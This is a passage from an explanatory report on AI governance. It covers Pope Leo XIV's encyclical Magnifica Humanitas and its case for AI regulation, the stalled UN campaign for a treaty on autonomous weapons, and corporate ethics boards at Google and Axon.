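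Representatives of the Abrahamic religions signed the Call at the Vatican in 2023, according to IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics*. A ceremony in Hiroshima in July 2024 drew eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories, and the chipmaker Qualcomm joined in June 2025. The religious signatures made it harder to dismiss the principles as the doctrine of one church, but they did not make the pledge enforceable.

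### From Francis to Leo

By then, Pope Francis had started calling for laws on AI. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he urged governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. That June he told the leaders of the G7 countries that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

In January 2025 two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and the other for culture and education, published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence (Aleteia, 2026). It covered schools, health care, work and war. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* says that the note also called for regulatory decisions at several levels of society, and describes it as groundwork for the encyclical that followed. An encyclical is a letter from the pope and carries much more authority in the Church than a departmental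 note.

Francis died in April 2025. Two days after his own election, his successor, Leo XIV, told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) had defended workers in the industrial revolution. Leo XIV saw AI as another such upheaval. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the launch, and a photograph in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) shows the Pope greeting him there.

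### The argument for law

The encyclical runs to more than 42,000 words in numbered paragraphs, only a few of which make the case for regulation. That case begins with the claim, in paragraph 104, that AI is not morally neutral. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, reflects someone's decision about which qualities matter, made before any employer uses it. This undercuts an argument often made against rules for developers, that a tool is neutral and the law should punish whoever misuses it. The OECD's summary of Leo's position is that AI is "a valuable tool" but can itself "shape decision-making processes". If he is right, designers share the responsibility for what their systems do, and a law that regulates only the uses of AI, as IBM wanted in 2023, leaves out some of the people responsible.

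In paragraph 106, Leo answers the possible objection that a developer who accepts all this and takes its responsibility seriously needs no law. He writes that "it is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract", as quoted in National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, and calls for strong legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users, and politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility. Mittelstadt had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by comparing AI with medicine. Coming from a pope, Leo's statement is also a judgement on the Rome Call, which offered principles and left their application to the signatories.

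In paragraph 107, Leo goes further and says that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what its morality is. This objection applies even to companies that are sincere about ethics, whereas the usual criticism is that they aren't. A company might consult good philosophers and successfully train its model to be honest and kind. Hundreds of millions of people would then ask the model about divorce, abortion or how to raise their children, and the answers would depend on choices made by a few dozen unelected employees whom the users can't remove. Even if those choices were excellent, the users would have had no part in them.

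Somebody has to choose, though, and governments might do it worse than companies. A government that controlled what a popular chatbot tells people would also be more dangerous than a company with the same control. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, raised this objection soon after the encyclical appeared. He praised Leo's concern for human dignity, then asked how anyone would stop governments from using "sweeping power over AI development" to censor and control their citizens.

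Leo provides the basis for a reply in paragraphs 71 and 72, where he applies the Catholic principle of subsidiarity to companies. Subsidiarity means that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself, but should help the smaller one when it can't cope. When Pius XI set out the principle in 1931, he was mainly worried about the state taking over the work of families, parishes and trade associations. A technology company can do much the same. For example, a school may have a policy on how pupils should use chatbots, then find that the supplier has already decided the matter through its settings.

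The principle restrains governments as well as companies, so it doesn't support the kind of state control that Sacks feared. It would allow a government to require audits of developers, but would count against letting a ministry decide what opinions a model expresses. The duty to help smaller bodies also justifies national and international rules, since no town council can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

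Subsidiarity is less useful for settling the American dispute over preemption, because both sides can appeal to it. Father Chris Kellerman, who runs the Jesuits' advocacy office in Washington, pointed out to the Jesuit magazine America that Leo does not take a side. He added that the Pope is more practical elsewhere, for example in recommending age limits on platforms.

Leo's most quoted demand, in paragraph 110, is that AI must be "disarmed". He meant weapons, among other things. Anthony Granado, who represents the US bishops in Washington, takes the word to mean slowing AI down. A legislator could therefore read it as a call to ban certain weapons or to slow the whole industry, and would have to decide which law to draft.

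### The missing institutions

Nine days before publishing the encyclical, the Vatican announced a commission on AI. It has representatives of four Vatican departments and three pontifical academies, and it first met on 17 June 2026, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). It coordinates the Holy See's response to AI, including the Church's own use of the technology, as National Catholic Register's *Vatican Sets Up Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Coordination is useful when seven offices are working on the same subject, but the commission does not provide the independent oversight that Leo had in mind, because its members all work for bodies that answer to him.

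He returned to oversight on 30 October 2026, in a speech to AI researchers at the Vatican. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he made five points:

1. The future of AI depends on human choices, and people may have to refuse some of its uses.
2. Machines are tools and should not have rights or legal personality.
3. Decisions about life, liberty and the use of force must stay under effective human control.
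4. AI must serve the common good, and the people who most need its benefits should share in them.
5. Many of the right ethical principles are already known, but the institutions to put them into practice are lacking, above all international ones.

He thought the last of these was perhaps the most urgent. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes his demand for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy for harm. The third point also bears on Sacks's objection. Leo's examples were a person on a list of suspects and a person in a border-control database. Governments keep such records, so he was evidently worried about state power too.

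In the speech, he did not describe an institution or say who would sit on an oversight body, whether it could stop a company from releasing a model, or which governments would have to agree. Warnock's committee had answered similar questions for embryo research, in enough detail to cover inspectors and lay members.

The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI and in 2023 published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports praise for the Church from the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark. His praise may be sincere, but he is hardly a neutral judge of an ally. The institute has no AI product to sell, but it gains respectability from a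 papal audience, as Microsoft and IBM did from the 2020 ceremony. The Vatican gains access to people who understand the technology.

### Citation and influence

Politicians have often cited the encyclical. In the summer of 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose congressional district includes part of Silicon Valley, co-led a delegation to meet the Pope. His office says he then wrote to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI to ask how they would align their technology with *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to the National Catholic Reporter, Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, read two paragraphs aloud at a press conference, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he would take the text on his summer holiday. None of this obliges anyone to act, and the chief executives don't have to answer Khanna's letter.

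Vice President JD Vance also praised the encyclical, but his reasons should worry Leo. Religion News Service quotes him as saying that the American government "is not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that the Church is. Leo had asked politicians not to abdicate their responsibility, but Vance's view would let them admire the encyclical and leave the morality of AI to the Church without passing any laws.

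The Church's lobbyists have also been active. On 2 June Kellerman sent congressional leaders a letter that turned the encyclical into policy suggestions on children, workers, inequality and defence. Granado told the National Catholic Register that everyone he had talked to was excited about the Pope. Both men are paid to promote the Church's views, so their optimism should be discounted somewhat. In Minnesota, legislative staff asked the Catholic Conference for its chaplain to lead a study group on the text, a small but specific sign of interest that the staff showed voluntarily.

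The measures that these Catholic advocates discuss are poor evidence of the encyclical's influence, because legislators had proposed them before it was published. Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act, which would cover some chatbots, had 76 co-sponsors and had been stuck in the Senate since 2025. In November 2025, Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced their bill to make employers report jobs lost to AI. Minnesota passed a law requiring parental consent for children's social media accounts, with the bishops' support, but the state's constitution required the regular session to end by 18 May, a week before Leo published the encyclical. A bill to keep minors from using chatbots for recreation, which the bishops also supported, failed in the same session. The US bishops had been urging Congress to act on AI before the encyclical, according to The Tablet.

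Granado saw a turning point in the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, eight days after the encyclical. The order asks AI companies to give the government access to certain models that might threaten security. *America* describes it as focused on national cybersecurity and generally optimistic about AI's effect on the economy, which differs from Leo's approach. The federal drafts of June and September 2026 are closer to what Leo wants, but their main safety provisions date back at least to Altman's 2023 testimony.

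Better evidence would be a law containing an idea distinctive to Leo, such as a duty on developers to give the public a say in the values they train into a model, which would follow from paragraph 107. Elham Tabassi, who directs the AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said soon after publication that she did not expect the encyclical to drive any legislation, though it might influence the conversation.

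Six months is too short a time to prove her right. *Rerum Novarum* held that a wage should be enough to support a frugal worker, and an American priest, John A. Ryan, later turned that principle into policy. His book *A Living Wage* (1906) estimated that a family needed at least $600 a year. He then helped write Minnesota's minimum wage law of 1913, which came 22 years after the encyclical and covered only women and children. If *Magnifica Humanitas* changes the law in the same way, it will probably be because someone like Ryan makes one of its principles specific enough to enforce.

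### Should Leo have gone further?

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, thought the encyclical should have gone further. His book with Simon Johnson, *Power and Progress* (2023), gives an idea of what that might involve. They argue that companies have steered technology towards replacing and monitoring workers, and that governments could redirect it by taxing digital advertising, breaking up the largest technology firms, and no longer taxing labour more heavily than machines.

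Kellerman's account of the Church's task offers a reply. He thinks the Church should not prescribe on technical matters beyond its expertise, but that its principles must be specific enough for lawmakers to use. If a pope recommended a tax rate for advertising, he would have to defend it against economists, and Catholics who accepted his moral premise could reasonably reject the rate. He would also lose some of his audience. *Magnifica Humanitas* appeals to both Democrats and Republicans partly because it doesn't endorse particular bills.

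The encyclical's generality is also its weakness, as Mittelstadt's point about abstract principles would suggest. It is not entirely abstract, because its demand for regulation was definite enough to make the investor Peter Thiel call the Pope a "Chinese communist agent". But Acemoglu has the stronger argument about institutions. Whether an oversight board can stop a release and who may sit on it are questions of power and accountability, on which Leo claims to have something to say, rather than technical questions about AI.

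### The Church's own record

The Catholic Church may seem a strange source of advice on accountability, because it covered up the sexual abuse of children for decades and the Pope is an absolute monarch in his own state. On 28 September 2026 he conceded that parts of the Church had sometimes been "abusive", but said he would not call sexual abuse in the Church "systemic", according to CNA's *Pope says concerns about AI 'should be taken seriously'* (2026). In 2021 an independent commission, set up by the French bishops and led by the former senior judge Jean-Marc Sauvé, concluded that abuse in the French Church was systemic. It estimated that clergy had abused about 216,000 children since 1950.

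As an argument against regulating AI, this is the genetic fallacy, because the Church's crimes have no bearing on whether developers need independent oversight. But those crimes do give people a good reason to reconsider accepting the encyclical's claims on a pope's authority, and legislators a good reason not to treat the Vatican as a model of how to run an oversight body.

The scandal strengthens Leo's case in paragraph 106. The Church had a detailed moral code, officials who sincerely believed in it, and its own courts, yet it protected abusers until journalists, prosecutors and outside commissions intervened. Few institutions show more clearly that principles are no substitute for independent oversight. Leo could have made the argument from his own Church's history, and it would have been more convincing if he had also accepted the French commission's word for what happened.

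### Religious reasons in public law

Another objection to the source is that a law on AI binds non-Catholics too. Atheists, Hindus and Baptists may reasonably ask why a pope's beliefs about God and human nature should affect what they can build or buy.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known answer. He held that citizens of a democracy owe one another reasons that others could accept without sharing their religion or philosophy, at least on constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he allowed people to bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, provided that "in due course" they also give political reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion. This condition, known as the proviso, also applies to secular philosophies, so a utilitarian legislator can't rely only on utilitarianism. It doesn't restrict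 what churches teach their members or publish to the world, which Rawls regarded as part of a society's background culture. The duty falls on officials and candidates, and on citizens when they act politically on fundamental questions.

Jürgen Habermas thought that this asked too much of believers, some of whom can't separate their political convictions from their faith or find secular words for them. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006) he argued that ordinary citizens may use purely religious language in public debate, but that only secular reasons should count in parliaments, courts and ministries. Religious arguments therefore have to be translated into secular terms before they can count there. Habermas wanted non-believers to help with this, because religious traditions may contain moral insights that secular thought has missed. His favourite example of a good translation was turning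 the belief that God made human beings in his image into the idea that all human beings have equal dignity.

On either view, Leo may write what he likes. The two philosophers differ more over an ordinary Catholic voter. Habermas would let her cite the encyclical as her only reason, while Rawls would expect her to eventually give her fellow citizens another one. Sheinbaum is a harder case because she read from the text as president of a constitutionally secular state. Rawls would ask whether she could also defend its conclusions on political grounds, while Habermas might want an office-holder to translate it into secular terms first.

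Most of the encyclical's demands don't depend on belief in God. The sponsors of SB 1047, for example, also wanted independent audits. The Rome Call had already expressed its idea of dignity in secular terms by borrowing the opening of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, that all human beings are born "free and equal in dignity and rights". Leo's refusal of legal personality for machines combines a contested claim about AI with a practical concern. He says in paragraph 99 that AI has no body and no experience of joy or pain, which some philosophers of mind dispute. His practical concern was that injured people would have to deal with a faceless entity while the responsible humans stayed out of sight. That concern doesn't depend on any belief about machine consciousness or God. Utah's legislature had already barred legal personhood for AI in 2024.

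Other parts are hard to translate into secular terms. Khanna told Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that people should embrace their "mortality and imperfections" instead of pursuing "the illusion of becoming godlike". For a Christian, wanting to be like God is the original sin. Someone who hopes AI will greatly extend human life has no such reason to think that hope is wrong. A law that restricted medical research on this ground alone would fail Rawls's test.

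The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff rejected both Rawls's and Habermas's versions of this approach. He argued that many believers think they have a duty to base their politics on their faith, and that requiring them to find other reasons is unfair. He would let everyone argue from their own convictions and then vote. Legislatures have often worked roughly this way, as Parliament did when it adopted Warnock's 14-day limit.

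## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

In May 2014, years before the Rome Call, the Holy See was one of five states that called for a ban on autonomous weapons at the first United Nations meeting of experts on the subject. The others were Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan. Because a treaty binds only the states that accept it, the campaign has to persuade the governments it wants to restrict, whereas California's legislators could pass SB 53 without the consent of the companies that opposed it.

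Human Rights Watch (2024) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data instead of human input. Someone switches the weapon on and sends it to an area, where its software compares what the sensors detect with a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The weapon attacks when the match is close enough. The person who launched it may not know what it will hit or when.

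Some autonomous weapons are decades old, such as the guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes drone casualties in Ukraine and Sudan, but these are not in themselves evidence about autonomous weapons, because a drone that a pilot steers by video is not autonomous. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, but armies have not yet deployed them widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

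### From a coalition to a deadline

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012. In April 2013 it helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that grew to more than 250 organisations in 70 countries. That spring Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged governments to suspend work on the weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and guards the law of war, took longer to reach a position. In May 2021 it recommended a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit what armies could target, where they could use the weapons and for how long. Most supporters of a treaty now want something similar and usually describe the aim as "meaningful human control".

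António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" in 2018. In October 2023 he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for a treaty by 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). They repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

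None of these campaigners makes weapons, so their call is clearly ethics-driven. The governments that support them are less disinterested, because a ban would require little of a country with no plans to build autonomous weapons and would restrain stronger neighbours that do plan to build them. Technology companies have played a smaller part in this campaign than in the debates over AI regulation in Brussels and Sacramento, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon partly concerned such weapons.

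### The argument from dignity

Heyns and many campaigners object to autonomous weapons even if they work perfectly. Their argument has four steps:

1. Killing a person is compatible with that person's dignity only if whoever decides on it can grasp what a human life is worth.
2. A machine cannot grasp this, because it does not live, suffer or die.
3. An autonomous weapon makes the decision to kill a particular person.
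4. Its victim therefore dies without anyone having weighed his life, and this violates his dignity even if he was a lawful target.

Critics mostly attack the claim about what dignity requires. A gunner who shells a trench five miles away doesn't weigh the lives of the men in it, and a frightened conscript may not deliberate at all. If those deaths also violate dignity, the argument applies to much of ordinary war and gives no special reason to ban autonomous weapons. A supporter can answer that the gunner could have refused to fire, whereas software that has matched a target profile has no capacity for mercy. That difference is real, but it has more to do with the possibility of restraint than with the victim's dignity.

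The claim that the machine decides is also open to dispute. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy any tank in a valley has made a decision about tank crews in general, and the machine only determines which of them die. This reply is strong for a short mission against tanks in an empty valley, but weak for a weapon that spends a month over a city searching for men of fighting age. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants to ban.

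Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* supports the second step by claiming that AI has no body and does not experience joy or pain. If a future machine did have experiences, this claim would no longer support the step, though the machine might still be a bad judge of whom to kill. The encyclical is more useful in denying that technology is morally neutral. For weapons, this means an engineer who decides which heat signature counts as a soldier shares responsibility for the deaths that follow.

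An earlier Vatican note, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), warned that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which conflicts with the principle that war must be a last resort.

### Could the machines spare civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case against a ban. He argues that a robot doesn't panic or take revenge, and that it can hold its fire until it has identified a target because it doesn't need to protect itself. He cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. By his argument, if machines killed fewer civilians than human troops do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The US government made a similar argument about humanitarian benefits in a 2018 paper for the UN talks.

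If the machines were more accurate, this would be a powerful objection to a total ban. Someone who insists on human judgement would have to justify the additional deaths to the victims' families by saying that a person had considered their relatives before killing them. But more accurate weapons could still kill more civilians overall if armies used them more often. For example, human crews might kill ten civilians in every hundred attacks and autonomous weapons six. If an army with autonomous weapons attacked twice as often, because it risked none of its own soldiers, it would kill twelve civilians for every ten it killed before. Arkin's argument also depends on machines that can tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, and he has supported a moratorium until they can.

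Campaigners also reply that nobody would answer for the machine's mistakes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmer may have warned that it could make such errors, the commander could not have predicted this error, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be blamed for its killings.

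The responsibility gap is narrower than Sparrow thought. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it often mistakes farmers for soldiers is reckless in the ordinary sense, and the law can hold him responsible. Errors that no one could have foreseen are harder, but the state can pay compensation for them even if no individual is guilty. A human who approves targets too quickly to examine them may leave much the same gap, a worry that the 2026 strikes on Iran revived. Responsibility is still a better basis for a treaty than dignity, because the argument doesn't depend on what dignity is and it leads to specific requirements: a named commander, a weapon whose behaviour he can predict, and limits on the time and area of its use. The argument supports strict regulation more than a complete ban.

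### Public conscience in the law of war

To give these moral arguments legal weight, campaigners cite an unusual provision in the law of war. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the great powers and smaller states such as Belgium could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, broke the deadlock with a clause for cases the treaty did not cover. In the modern wording, people in such cases remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

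Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On the narrow reading, it only stops a state from arguing that anything no treaty forbids is lawful. On the broad reading, a weapon that outrages public conscience is unlawful for that reason alone. Human Rights Watch relied on the clause in 2018 to argue for a ban. The International Court of Justice praised the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but found no complete prohibition of them there or anywhere else. Public conscience alone is therefore unlikely to make autonomous weapons unlawful.

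The public conscience is also hard to determine. In a 2018 Ipsos poll commissioned by the campaign, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons. But in a 2016 survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much less opposed when they heard that the weapons would protect their own troops. The clause is more useful as a reason to negotiate a treaty than as a substitute for one.

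### The ban on blinding lasers

The best precedent for the campaign is a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, and the ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Doctors explained that a laser could instantly destroy a retina and that no treatment would restore sight. The ICRC argued that this was cruelty without military need, since an army only has to put an enemy out of action temporarily.

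Blinding laser weapons were close to deployment. The US Army was developing a laser to fit on a rifle, and a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for sale. The United States resisted a ban until September 1995, when the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind. Six weeks later, states adopted the ban by consensus as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons.

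The moral argument probably made a difference, because states gave up the weapon before a war had shown its effects. But the Pentagon also had a selfish reason to want the ban, since enemies with cheap lasers could have blinded American pilots. The ban was narrow enough that armies could still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident.

| | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
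|---|---|---|
| What a treaty would ban | A device built to blind | A way of operating, which a software update can add to an existing drone |
| Military value | Low, since armies had other ways to disable a soldier | High, since the weapon keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link |
| United States | Dropped its opposition before the conference | Resisted binding rules |
| Investment | Prototypes and a few products | Large programmes in several countries |
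| Evidence of the harm | A blinded soldier | A death that looks like any other in war |

Low military value was probably the most important of these conditions. The ICRC could tell generals in 1995 that they would lose almost nothing, and nobody can honestly tell them that today. Jamming gives any army that relies on drones a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. Inspection is also difficult, because two drones that look identical may differ in their code. A government that suspects its enemy of cheating therefore has a reason to cheat first.

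### What the votes in New York measure

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Human Rights Watch, and those for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The 2026 figure comes from the campaign itself, in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

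| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | – | – | – |

Small changes from year to year mean little, because the count can shift within weeks. In 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes first, recorded 156 votes in favour, and the full Assembly recorded 164 a few weeks later. The change in the American vote matters more, since the United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025. China abstained in all three years. The countries that abstained in 2024 included Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all have reason to fear a Russian attack and may want such weapons for their own defence.

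The large majorities also exaggerate the support for a treaty, because the resolutions asked for little. The 2023 text requested a report. The 2024 text set up informal consultations but did not order negotiations, which Human Rights Watch attributes to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States. In 2025 the Assembly only encouraged "further exchanges" and asked the CCW's members to finish their preparatory work. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called this "extremely disappointing". Only 42 states had joined a statement that September saying they were ready to negotiate on the existing draft.

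Support for a treaty itself was still broad. Halfway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in September 2026 they agreed on a text defining these weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, should start negotiations.

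Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. An arms-control expert told Deen that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak, and that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or its rules. Delegates spent the week in informal meetings instead. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

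Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording as it weakened:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon, the draft called for a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
3. That night, the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts.
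4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 a.m. they would only "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for the treaty, but Deen's expert and the press agree with him on the final text. A group of government experts will work on the instrument and report in 2028. The decision doesn't state that the instrument will be binding, and Russia or the United States can veto the instrument whatever its terms. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

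Russia is most clearly to blame, having reportedly refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". But Stanciuc reports that, according to two EU diplomats, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Under a consensus rule, governments that dislike a treaty can let another country veto it, so it is hard to tell how many others would have accepted a treaty if Russia had.

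Thirteen years of campaigning have produced no binding rule. The moral argument has had some influence on diplomacy, since "human control" is now a standard term in the talks and many governments accept the two-part treaty that the ICRC recommended. But it has not persuaded the states with the most to lose from a treaty.

Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves. Campaigners and friendly governments did so for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster bombs in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official cited by Deen, thinks a similar move depends on whether the talks of 2027 and 2028 make progress and whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to negotiate elsewhere. Such a treaty would at first bind mainly countries that had no plans to use the weapons, though it could make them harder to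 buy and more embarrassing to use. It could also lose members later. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

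## Company ethics boards at Google, Axon and Anthropic

A company's ethics board is in a weak position because the company creates it, picks its first members and can usually close it. But some boards can make their advice harder for the company to ignore. Google set up a council in 2019 that could only advise. Axon, an American maker of police equipment, had a board that published its advice, and most of its members resigned in protest in 2022. Anthropic created a trust that elects most of the company's directors.

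### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker, the executive responsible, said it would consider hard questions arising under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness (Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was also on the EU's expert group, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions but did not promise to follow its advice.

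On 1 April a group of employees published a letter demanding James's removal because of views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed it (Common Dreams, 2019). A second member, Dyan Gibbens, ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. MIT Technology Review called her a contentious choice because thousands of Google employees had protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI for drone imaging. A third, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, gave up his seat. On 4 April Google ended the council, which had not yet met, saying that in the current environment it "can't function as we wanted".

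Google had said it wanted diverse perspectives, and appointing James, a prominent conservative, was defensible on that ground. The employees thought the appointment endorsed her views. Google could not satisfy both sides. Closing the council was the least disruptive option because no product or decision depended on it, while a fight with thousands of engineers would have been far more damaging. The employees had more influence over the council than it was ever likely to have over Google, although they had no formal role in the company's ethical oversight.

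### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon makes Taser stun guns and dominates the US market for police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board whose members included academics, technologists and former police chiefs. Axon did not have to follow the board's advice, but the board could publish it.

The board's first report, in June 2019, dealt with face recognition, which compares faces on video with a database of photographs. The members concluded that the technology was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. They set several conditions for reconsidering:

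1. The software would have to be far more accurate, and equally accurate for people of different races and sexes.
2. There would have to be evidence of real benefits.
3. No police force should adopt it without an open, democratic decision by the community it serves.

Even then, the board left open whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be ethical.

Even a small error rate can make most face recognition alerts wrong. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 faces, ten of which belong to people on a watch list. If the software recognises nine of those ten and wrongly matches one in a thousand of everyone else, it will produce nine correct alerts and about ten false ones. An officer who receives an alert is then slightly more likely to be facing someone who is not on the list than someone who is, and may already have a hand on a gun if the list is of violent people.

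Axon accepted the advice, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would not put face-matching products on its body cameras for the time being. This was a real success for an ethics board, but Axon gave up little, because the product did not yet work well enough and politicians were turning against it that year. San Francisco had banned its police from using face recognition a month earlier, and in October California barred it from police body cameras for three years. Unlike California's law, Axon's promise was voluntary, so the company could change its mind at any time.

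### The Taser drone

In the spring of 2022 Axon asked the board to consider a small pilot study in which police would use a Taser-armed drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the study. Since Axon might go ahead anyway, the members also set out the controls a responsible study would need, and they began work on a public report.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Smith announced a much bigger plan, to install Taser drones in schools that remote operators could use to disable a gunman within 60 seconds. The board had never reviewed this version, and its members objected publicly the same day. On 5 June, as nine of the twelve members were resigning, Axon paused the project. The nine published a joint statement the next day, which said that before the announcement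 they had pleaded with the company to pull back, and that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

Smith said he was pausing to consult more widely, and he regretted that the members had left before he could answer their questions. Outsiders had also widely criticized the school plan, so the resignations may not have been decisive. Still, Smith had announced this far more ambitious plan a few weeks after a private vote against a modest pilot, and he paused it within three days of the public objections and resignations.

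### The trial in Edmonton

Axon later set up a new advisory council, and in December 2025 it returned to face recognition. Police in Edmonton, Canada, said in an announcement carried by the radio station CFWE (2025) that they were the first in the world to test its face-recognition body cameras. Up to 50 officers wore them. According to the news agency UNB, the main watch list included 6,341 people the police had flagged as violent, armed or otherwise dangerous, and a second list included 724 people with serious outstanding warrants.

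The eventual aim was to warn officers about dangerous people nearby. During the trial, however, the cameras sent no alerts to officers on duty, and specialists reviewed the matches afterwards, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. This removed the most immediate danger, that an officer would act on a false match, but left the objection to scanning the faces of passers-by who were suspected of nothing.

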